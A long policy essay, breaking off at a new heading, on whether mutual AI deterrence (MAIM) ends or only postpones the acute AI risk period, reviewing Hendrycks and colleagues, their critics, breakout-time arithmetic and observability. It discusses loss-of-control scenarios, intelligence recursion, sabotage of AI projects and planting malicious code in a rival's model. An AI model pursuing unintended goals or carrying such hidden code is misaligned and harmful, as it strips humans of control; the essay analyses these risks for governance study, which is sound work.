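# Does mutual AI deterrence end the acute risk period or only postpone it?

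## What is the acute risk period, and what would count as ending it?

Under mutual AI deterrence, rival states hold back from building the most dangerous AI systems because each threatens to sabotage the other's attempt. The best-known account, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Strategists disagree about whether such a standoff could work. Even if one held for ten years before collapsing, it may have got the world past the worst of the danger or only delayed a catastrophe, and the two cases would look much the same during those ten years.

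The acute risk period is the time in which someone could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Because prevention has to be reliable to end the period, a few years without a catastrophe are not enough, and neither is a decision by the leading states to hold back if they could reverse it the next year.

### Some terms

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity, whether economic, scientific or military. Under either definition, a state that controlled such a system could probably overpower one that did not.

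Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Barnett and Scher call the resulting feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Strategists worry mainly about its speed, because a small early lead could become enormous before rivals had time to respond.

Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems disempower humanity while pursuing goals that nobody wanted them to have. Barnett and Scher use the phrase to mean humanity losing control of its own future, rather than one laboratory losing control of one system. They expect this outcome by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon, because alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the objectives their makers intend, is immature. Many researchers think the outcome is less likely than that. Whatever its exact odds, the scenario matters here because it does not depend on rivalry,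 so a state could lose control of its AI even if it had no enemies.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which a rival could find and damage.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "acute risk period" goes back at least to a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before. A good future would have to follow a stable period in which people could improve their judgement and solve the technical problems without hurry, and that stable period would have to follow the end of the acute risk period. MIRI argued for this order because people who must make irreversible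 decisions about the whole future under the time pressure of a threatened catastrophe will probably make them very badly.

This is a fairly modest standard. The period ends once people are safe enough to stop rushing, even if they have not settled what the future should look like or solved alignment.

MIRI's 2017 account of how the period would end was much more ambitious. MIRI expected actors to need a "risk-mitigating technology". A project with a large lead and an unusually good understanding of its own system would develop it using a deliberately limited artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI). A follow-up note, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that these steps were what MIRI would be least surprised to see, assuming things had gone well, and not its own plan.

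In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) still wrote of "ending the acute risk period", but the institute now put policy first, in particular an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. A standoff does not closely resemble either the 2017 plan or the 2024 one. It blocks the 2017 plan, since rivals would sabotage a project with a large lead, and it produces something like the 2024 halt without the agreement.

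*Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, uses the phrase more broadly. It covers any time when all of civilization could be destroyed, including by nuclear war, and the period ends only when humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. No treaty or deterrent could meet that test, so it is of little use for comparing them. But the entry is right to count nuclear war, because a standoff that made an AI catastrophe less likely and a great-power war more likely would reduce one danger while increasing another. Barnett and Scher, comparing four strategies, rate a world of mutual sabotage threats as medium risk for loss of control, low for misuse and high for war. Those ratings are their judgement, not measurements, but they are a good reason to include deaths from the standoff itself in any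 total.

### Existential security and the time of perils

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a related goal called "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which it could not recover. Michael Aird's *What is existential security?* (2020) restates the goal as low total risk across all time.

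Ord's example shows why keeping the risk low is the hard part. If humanity got existential risk down to 1% a century and held it there, it would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%, however many centuries went by. Aird adds that a constant risk can be good enough if it is tiny and the future is finite, since a risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

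The "time of perils" is Carl Sagan's phrase for the period in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit that power. The philosopher David Thorstad turns this idea into a model in *High risk, low reward*. In the model, humanity faces a high risk *r* in each of *N* centuries and a much lower risk from then on, so its chance of reaching safety is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Thorstad uses the model to estimate the value of reducing risk today, which depends on how long the perilous period lasts and how low the risk is afterwards. For example, suppose the risk is 20% a century during the perilous period and 0.1% a century afterwards, and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The action is worth about sixteen centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of one century if it lasts fifty.

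Researchers disagree about whether any such drop in risk is coming. EA Forum's *Time of perils* cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Thorstad doubts this. He points out that pessimists think the present is dangerous because technology has become so powerful, and that future technology will be more powerful still. He also thinks those who hope humanity will grow wiser give too little detail. He sets aside, as too large for his paper, the argument that AI could end the perilous period by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. A standoff is meant to stop any one state from reaching that position. It therefore blocks this way of ending the period, and anyone who thinks a standoff ends the danger has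 to identify another way.

Existential security concerns every existential risk over all of time, and the time of perils spans centuries. The acute risk period is narrower because it concerns only AI and lasts years or decades, but it also includes global catastrophes that are not existential. Ord and Thorstad's focus on total risk still applies.

### Ending the danger and postponing it

The world's chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ), where each *r* is the risk of catastrophe in that year. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, so the figures below are only illustrative, and 2% is not anyone's estimate. They show how yearly risks combine over time.

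| Yearly risk (illustrative) | Total after 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 18% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 2% at first, halving every five years | 11% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.5% for 15 years, then 2% | 5% | 24% | 54% | 83% |
| 0.5% for 15 years, then halving every five years | 5% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

If the annual risk stays at 2%, the cumulative risk approaches 100%. If the annual risk starts at 2% and halves every five years, the cumulative risk levels off at about 14%. After the first decade the two totals differ by only seven percentage points, so surviving a decade is weak evidence about whether the risk is constant or falling.

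The total risk stays below 100% only if the yearly risks, added up for ever, come to a finite sum, so the yearly risk has to fall fast enough. If it is 2% divided by the number of the year (2% in the first year, 1% in the second, about 0.67% in the third and so on), the total still approaches 100%. But it reaches only about 25% after a million years, so the point has little practical importance for governments.

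The total risk has to be small as well as bounded. In the halving case it is 14%, or about one chance in seven, which few people would call safe, but most of that risk falls in the early years. Someone who survives the first ten years faces about 4% from then on, and someone who survives twenty-five faces about 0.5%. We can therefore say the acute risk period has ended once the remaining risk, added up over all later years, is bounded and small. In the constant case the period never ends, because the remaining risk is always 100%.

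### What postponement is worth

In the third row of the table, the standoff only postpones the danger. It cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% for fifteen years, then fails, and the old risk returns. Those fifteen years carry about as much risk as four years at 2%, so the standoff delays the danger by about eleven years without otherwise changing it. Eleven more years of life for billions of people would still be an enormous good, even if the delay had no other benefit.

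The length of the exposure also matters. By Thorstad's formula, a world has a 67% chance of reaching safety whether it faces a 2% risk each year for twenty years or a 1% risk each year for forty. A standoff that halved the yearly risk but doubled the wait for a real solution would leave the odds unchanged.

So the value of a postponement depends mostly on what people do with the time. In the fourth row, they use the fifteen years to build something that keeps the risk falling afterwards, and the total never passes 11%. Barnett and Scher defend a global halt because alignment may need decades of dedicated work, and they describe gaining that time as the first major hurdle. They also list as a drawback of their proposal that it is not a complete strategy. A footnote in Bourgon's update reports that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of MIRI's leading figures, think people at their present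 level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to their smarter successors.

One commenter on that update argued that if even a long delay gives little chance of solving alignment, a temporary pause only postpones the inevitable. Another replied that the pause should therefore be indefinite, or at least last until there is worldwide agreement to proceed. They disagreed mainly about whether the extra time could be put to good use, and less about the value of delay itself.

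States could also use the fifteen years to stockpile chips and improve their methods in secret, and the risk might then come back at 4% a year instead of 2%. The fifty-year total would be 78%, higher than the 64% with no standoff.

### Three candidate answers

A standoff could turn out to be a lasting settlement. The threat of sabotage would then keep the yearly risk, including the risk of war, very low for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI. No other arrangement would need to replace the standoff, and the total risk would stay small because the standoff never broke down. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "potentially stable" and add that maintaining it could require care.

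Mutual deterrence could lower the acute risk only temporarily. The risk would return if a rival could no longer detect or stop a dangerous project, or if a state outside the arrangement caught up.

The standoff could also lead to verified agreements, in which states limit AI development and can check that the others are complying. It would then need to last only until states could rely on inspections instead of threats. Barnett and Scher note that if states stabilised the standoff by letting each other monitor more and giving up some of their data centres, the result would look much like what they call an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They also warn that states which no longer feared each other might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, so an agreement that dealt only with the rivalry could leave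 the risk of losing control of AI unchanged.

Whether deterrence is a settlement or a pause depends on whether the conditions for successful sabotage last as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Deterrence can be a passage only if verification is ready before the standoff would fail.

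## How is the standoff meant to work, and how long did its authors mean it to last?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in March 2025. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the Center for AI Safety identified them as its director, a former chief executive of Google and the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would fear two outcomes if it learned that a rival was close to superintelligence. The rival might keep control of the system and use it to overpower everyone else, or it might lose control of the system, which could then harm everyone, including the rival. They conclude that either outcome would put other states' survival at risk, so those states have reason to stop the project without first working out which is more likely.

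### Why success and failure both threaten other states

A state with superintelligence could design weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that lets a state find its rivals' nuclear submarines and a breakthrough in missile defence. Either could weaken a rival's second strike, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The threat of that retaliation is the main reason not to attack the rival.

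That September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja published a long reply to MAIM's critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that the ability to keep producing new weapons matters more than any specific weapon. They also doubt that promises would help. In their example, a US promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not make Russia feel safe.

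The lead would most plausibly come from an intelligence recursion. In the interview, Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that builds an AI able to do their work, then runs 100,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either superpower could pull decisively ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could make even a lead of a few months decisive. Nobody has run a fully autonomous recursion, so neither side has direct evidence of how fast one would go. If a lack of chips or experiments slowed the research, a rival's success would be much less frightening.

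A loss of control would endanger allies as well as rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a state's allies would have good reason to object if it began a recursion, because humans would supervise the process very little.

A government needs to accept only one half of this argument to have a motive for sabotage, but Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that governments would see far enough ahead to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is a good reason to expect the means of sabotage to exist, but a weaker reason to expect a president to order an attack on a nuclear-armed rival because of a theory about AI research.

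### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues list the options open to a worried state in rising order of severity:

1. **Espionage.** The state finds out what the rival's AI projects are doing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly damage the project, so that the finished AI performs badly. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
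3. **Overt cyberattacks.** The state disrupts data centres or their power supply and accepts that the rival will notice.
4. **Physical strikes.** The state destroys the data centres.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens things the rival values that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview. The threat of them still matters, because a rival that expected only cyberattacks could concentrate on defending against those. One commenter on the paper's LessWrong launch post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, praised it for openly including conventional missile strikes.

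The ladder works only if AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A state could try to fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the AI research it was trying to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a giant data centre would add several years to its construction, during which a rival could sabotage the building site.

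### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the "default" because they think it follows from the situation and does not need a treaty. Rivals have the motive and the means to sabotage a dangerous project. Once every state recognises this, a state considering a bid for dominance must expect to lose its project before completing it. In their paper's abstract they go further, writing that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers.

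Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview, two weeks after publication. He told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought this way. The two statements are consistent if the "default" refers to vulnerability. AI projects were already open to sabotage in 2025, but deterrence also needs governments that make the threat and rivals that believe it, and by Hendrycks's account that had not happened yet.

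MAIM is also a policy that its supporters want governments to adopt. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the paper "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urged policymakers to put it into practice. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that without any policy, there would be "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack early and on poor information. Their proposals are meant to turn this into something calmer and more predictable.

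They use the same distinction to answer critics who worry about war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warn that a state might sabotage a rival too early because its intelligence was wrong, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries the danger of mistaken attacks, and that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance. Their answer is persuasive if states would attack each other's projects anyway. But if most governments would not otherwise consider sabotage, MAIM could cause some of the attacks by making sabotage respectable.

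The authors chose a standoff partly because they rejected the alternatives. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody could check whether others were complying. They also reject a state-led "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, since rivals would notice it and respond. Deterrence appeals to them because states can begin it before they trust each other.

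### Why the threat is preemptive

The threat in MAIM works differently from the nuclear threat its name recalls. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return. The retaliation comes too late to save the victim, so the threat is useful only if fear of it prevents the attack. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment: discouraging an act by threatening a penalty for it.

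MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an act by making it likely to fail. A state disables its rival's project before it produces superintelligence, so the sabotage is useful even if the threat of it deterred nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues were inconsistent about this in the original paper, writing of "preventive sabotage" in the abstract and a "retaliatory response" in the conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja later clarified that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and that its closest parallel is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

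Some familiar requirements of nuclear deterrence therefore do not apply. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state might not know who had sabotaged it. This would be a serious problem for a threat of punishment, because the victim has to know whom to punish. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who did it. Anonymity does create a different danger, because a state that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong one.

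Preemptive sabotage also has to come before the rival's AI is strong enough to defend itself, so states must notice the threat in time. A nuclear power, by contrast, can retaliate an hour or a day after an attack, provided its weapons survive. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it is faster, states could draw their redlines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage, at an earlier stage of development.

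They do not think these redlines have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying the threshold. No rival has taken down the American power grid, which is some evidence that vague threats can deter. But a cyberattack on a power grid is obvious, whereas states could easily disagree about whether a particular research programme had become "fully autonomous".

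The deepest objection from Rehman and colleagues is that a state has nothing to lose by defying the threat. It gives up its project if it obeys and at worst loses the same project to sabotage if it doesn't, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would convince rivals of its intentions and justify harsher measures. They add that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race, if the threat steered that state away from a recursion and towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence, but it lowers the standard, because a rival that keeps building superintelligence by safer and slower methods still poses a danger to other states, only later.

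### How long it was supposed to last

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the likely result of the standoff is a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", and that it is "not meant to persist for decades". Hendrycks and Khoja hope it can prevent destabilizing development, and the conflict that would come with it, "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. They contrast this with nuclear deterrence, which has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century.

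The authors give no number, but "some years" and "not decades" together suggest a range from a few years to perhaps fifteen or twenty. This is an intention rather than a forecast, and the authors do not calculate how long the conditions for sabotage will last. The phrases do show that they would count the standoff as a success if it lasted until a working system of inspections could replace it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM gives states time they can use to reach something better, not that it ends the acute risk period.

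### What comes after

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly describe something better than the standoff at the end of their paper. In their scenario, states use AI to grow richer, and their leaders see more to gain from trading with each other. Relations improve until they reach a détente, an easing of tension like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. States could then begin "a slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", accepting very little risk and negotiating in advance how to share the benefits. The result would be a superintelligence that no single state had built to dominate the others.

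Elsewhere in the paper they argue that any attempt at a recursion should follow extensive preparation and take place in a controlled environment, because states under extreme competitive pressure will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks gave the same condition in the interview. He expected states to forestall superintelligence unless its builders proceeded multilaterally or with clear benefit-sharing, and he added that this would be "much later on".

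This ending is attractive, but the authors say very little about how to reach it. They do not say which states would supervise the recursion, how small a risk would count as low, or who would decide that alignment was good enough to begin. It is also unclear whether supervision could make a recursion safe. The authors also do not explain why economic growth should lead to détente. The United States and China became rivals in AI while trading heavily with each other, and growth would also pay for more chips.

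Cold War arms control also took longer than the authors' timetable allows. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles, twenty-three years later, in 1972, and only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. States might move faster this time because they can learn from that example, but they have much less room for delay if the standoff is not to last for decades, as the authors want.

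Hendrycks and Khoja supply one of the missing steps, from a minimal form of MAIM to more stable ones. The minimal form, they say, needs no new treaties and relies on spying and the threat of sabotage. In the more stable forms, states also verify what their rivals are doing and enforce agreed limits. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" from one to the other, because rivals would rather be able to see and restrain each other's projects than face an all-out race. But the more stable forms they describe are still deterrence regimes, with better information. Moving from there to a jointly supervised superintelligence would take another, much more ambitious agreement.

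### Keeping the standoff and leaving it

The paper's practical proposals are more detailed than its ending. Most would help keep the standoff from turning into a war, and a few could also help states replace it.

| Measure | What it involves | Keeps the standoff or helps states leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear escalation ladder | States make known what they would sabotage and how they would escalate | Keeps |
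| No fortified data centres | States agree to leave large AI projects open to sabotage | Keeps |
| Remote data centres | States build away from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people | Keeps |
| Transparency | States show rivals enough to tell ordinary AI services from destabilizing projects | Both |
| AI-assisted inspection | An AI system examines a site and reports whether it complies, without revealing its secrets | Both |
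| Joint off-switch | States share a means of shutting down dangerous projects | Mainly helps states leave |

A clear escalation ladder reduces the chance that one side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. But it gives states no way to stop threatening each other, and they could refine it for twenty years without coming any closer to an agreement. Leaving data centres unprotected, which the authors compare to the ABM Treaty, has the same limitation. Both measures make the threat of sabotage safer and more believable, so their value depends on how well that threat works.

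While the standoff lasts, transparency spares ordinary AI services from attacks by nervous rivals, and it could later become the basis for formal inspections. In the interview, Hendrycks compared it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over each other's territory.

AI-assisted inspection could go further by addressing an old problem in arms control. Human inspectors who see enough to confirm that a laboratory is keeping its promises may also see enough to steal its methods. An AI inspector could study the code on site and report only whether the laboratory had complied. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this is speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI.

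The joint off-switch comes closest to replacing sabotage, since states could use it to stop a dangerous project without attacking anyone. But the threat of sabotage would probably remain. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept limits on AI without a robust way to "detect and deny violations", and if a state refused to let others switch off its project, they would still have to choose between sabotaging it and letting it continue.

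## What must stay true for the threat of sabotage to hold a rival back?

A government can sabotage a rival's project only if it finds out about the project in time and has some way to damage it. Barnett and Scher think the stability of a standoff depends on three factors: how well one state can see what another's AI projects are doing (visibility), how much damage it could do to them (sabotage capability), and how long a state would need to go secretly from permitted AI capabilities to dangerous ones (breakout time). All three can change, so a threat that works one year may no longer work a few years later.

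### Responding before the breakout

Barnett and Scher's basic requirement is that states can detect and answer a dangerous project faster than any one country can complete it. Splitting the answer into steps gives an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to disrupt < breakout time

Detection starts when the rival goes beyond what other states would tolerate and ends when an intelligence service reports the project to its government. Decision then lasts until leaders order an attack, and disruption lasts from that order until the project stops. Nobody has measured these times for a superintelligence project, so the numbers below are assumptions.

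| Assumed case | Detect | Decide | Disrupt | Total response | Breakout time | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre, then a long training run | 5 months | 2 months | 3 months | 10 months | 18 months | Yes, with 8 months to spare |
| Recursion on chips the rival already owns | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months | No, a month too late |

In the first case, the rival has to build a data centre, fill it with chips and train a model for months, so the watching state could take twice as long as expected over any one step of its response and still act in time. In the second case, the rival already has a large fleet of AI systems writing software, and one day it sets them to designing their successors in the same buildings. The watching state acts too late, even though it responds more than twice as fast as in the first case.

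A state can shorten its response by preparing. If its hackers were already inside the rival's systems, they might disrupt them in a week, and leaders who had agreed on a plan beforehand might decide in two weeks. The response in the second case would then take about two and three-quarter months, just under the limit. But those leaders would have only two weeks to judge whether the evidence justified attacking a nuclear power.

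States could also lengthen the breakout time. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They warn that this might not be enough, because once AI systems can automate AI research, a state might break out quickly even with little hardware. Governments might then have to delete those systems too, and it would be hard to check that a rival had kept no copy.

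The condition must also hold in both directions. The United States must be able to stop a Chinese project in time, and China must be able to stop an American one. Each inequality has different numbers, and if only one holds, one state can race while the other cannot.

### What rivals can see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, makes the most detailed case against assuming that states can see each other's AI progress. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold mainly worries that states will watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much and are hard to detect by satellite.

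His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and hardware than American companies used for their best models, and it surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. Their surprise is good evidence that an intelligence service can miss an important improvement in methods. It is weaker evidence that one would miss a breakout, because R1 brought China closer to the American frontier but not past it, and DeepSeek published the model instead of hiding it.

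Arnold also points out that an intelligence service would have many laboratories to watch. At least a dozen in the United States develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, and others do so in allied countries. A service might follow most of them closely and still miss one. If frontier training comes to need less computing power, even more organisations would need watching.

Spying is probably easier for China than for the United States. American laboratories have had lax security, while China's leading companies work closely with a state that has few legal limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese companies often publish their models, which Arnold mentions as an advantage for the Americans. But a published model reveals little about an unpublished one, and a company attempting a secret breakout would have no reason to publish.

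Chinese intelligence could report accurately on an American project, and China's leaders could still fail to see why it mattered. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are wrong, leaders who share them could underestimate the project. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than finding out what a laboratory is working on today.

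#### False alarms

A state can also see a threat that isn't there. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States then attacks, it starts a conflict over a mistake.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because real breakouts would be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is breaking out, and that an intelligence service catches 90% of real breakouts but also raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet years. About 27% of its alarms would be real. Over twenty quiet years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Even a good warning system therefore becomes dangerous if a standoff lasts long enough and leaders act on every alarm.

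Leaders could wait for more evidence. A second warning, as reliable as the first and independent of it, would raise the chance that the threat was real from 27% to about 87%. But waiting leaves less time to respond, and the two warnings might not be independent. Arnold expects states to run disinformation campaigns to make their projects look less advanced than they are, and a rival that knew this would trust reassuring evidence less.

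Each side may also fear that a false alarm is about to lead the other to attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the difficulty of seeing what rival laboratories are doing comes with any race to superintelligence, and they answer RAND's warning about mistaken attacks the same way. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make Chinese laboratories easier to see, but that does not show that deterrence would work. If a state cannot detect a breakout in time, its threat of sabotage is weak, even if other strategies have the same problem.

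#### How much security is too much?

Better security makes an AI project harder to steal from and harder to watch. Barnett and Scher think a standoff needs laboratories secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. This would be an odd thing to ask of a company, because its security staff would have to stop most intruders while leaving a way in for the most capable ones.

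The same weakness lets a rival steal the AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter who defended MAIM under their article said such theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would make dominance less likely, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control, because two governments would then have a dangerous system instead of one.

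### How long a breakout would take

The dispute over breakout time is mostly about how long an intelligence recursion would take. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives his own views rather than the institute's, David Abecassis worries that the recursion would happen too fast for rivals to respond. Arnold has a similar worry and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

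Hendrycks and Khoja's answer of "months to years" includes both cases in the table, so it doesn't show that a rival would have time to respond. A state that needs four months to respond could stop a recursion that took a year, but not one that took three months. Their projections could be right and the standoff could still fail, if the recursion finished near the fast end of their range.

Delaney argues that threats of sabotage are most useful when recursive improvement is neither very slow nor very fast, because a rival then has both a reason to attack and time to do it. If AI improved slowly enough, no state would get a decisive lead and rivals would have less reason to attack, while very fast improvement would leave them no time to act. Delaney expects a lead to take months to years to develop, and thinks a sudden jump in capabilities would be surprising given how steadily AI has progressed.

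Even a slow recursion might give no clear warning. Abecassis argues that AI will automate research bit by bit. A laboratory's researchers might rely on AI for a third of their work one year and two-thirds the next, with no single day on which the research becomes autonomous. A rival could protest at each step without finding one that seemed worth a war. Strategists call this "salami slicing", since an aggressor takes what it wants in steps too small to provoke a war.

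The obvious remedy is the earlier redline that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but Abecassis sees a problem with drawing the line at particular capabilities. A model trained to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a ban on models that are good at AI research could amount to a ban on the best programming models. Developers can also improve a finished model considerably by training it further or giving it better tools, so a model could pass a test in January and cross the line in June.

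Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A chip factory is much easier to identify than a research programme that has become too autonomous, and a state that built one would still need a long time to develop superintelligence. But states would have to give up many useful AI systems along with the dangerous ones.

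#### A gradual path to superintelligence

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that the kind of breakout MAIM is meant to stop will happen. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even very intelligent AI would have to wait for biology experiments and for factories to produce new weapons. If he is right, a rival would never face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat.

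The argument is strongest for developments in the physical world and weaker for software, because an AI system could test many of its own improvements inside a data centre without waiting for a factory. Mazarr also admits that leaders might expect a sudden breakthrough even if none was coming, and they would act on that belief.

In earlier work with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, Mazarr pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked would in effect have a veto over the whole strategy. The inequality therefore does not allow for even a slightly late response.

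### Delay without denial

Abecassis judges deterrence by seven conditions, which he draws partly from Mazarr's earlier work on the subject:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the redline.
2. Other states can monitor the redline.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They have a credible ability to carry out the threat.
5. They have a credible will to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
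7. The rival responds to costs and benefits, even if it is not perfectly rational.

He considers unclear redlines the main flaw in MAIM. He also thinks MAIM has difficulty meeting the fourth and sixth conditions, because sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. He thinks a delay would not be enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will.

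He argues on practical grounds that developers would probably notice tampering, because they follow a model's performance closely while they train it, and that they could then go back to a copy saved before the attack. Malware that destroyed hardware would have to work on different kinds of chips, at different sites, under different operators. Once the first machines failed, someone could turn off the power to the rest. Even Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this sort, probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

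Abecassis also draws on two war games about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether. He calls this a limited sample, and a game's outcome depends heavily on what its designers think sabotage can do.

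Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that there would be too many targets. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney collects the best replies. One is that the computing power used for AI is still very concentrated, so an attacker might not have to hit hundreds of sites. Another is that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a continent and set AI back by years. That would address the number of targets, but it would also be a nuclear attack, so it supports Mazarr's point as much as it rebuts it.

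Sabotage could also hold a rival back without destroying anything. According to Delaney, China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans might then be afraid to use the model in their armed forces, where they would most need it to gain a military advantage. Restoring a saved copy would not help if they could not tell which copies were clean.

#### When a delay is enough

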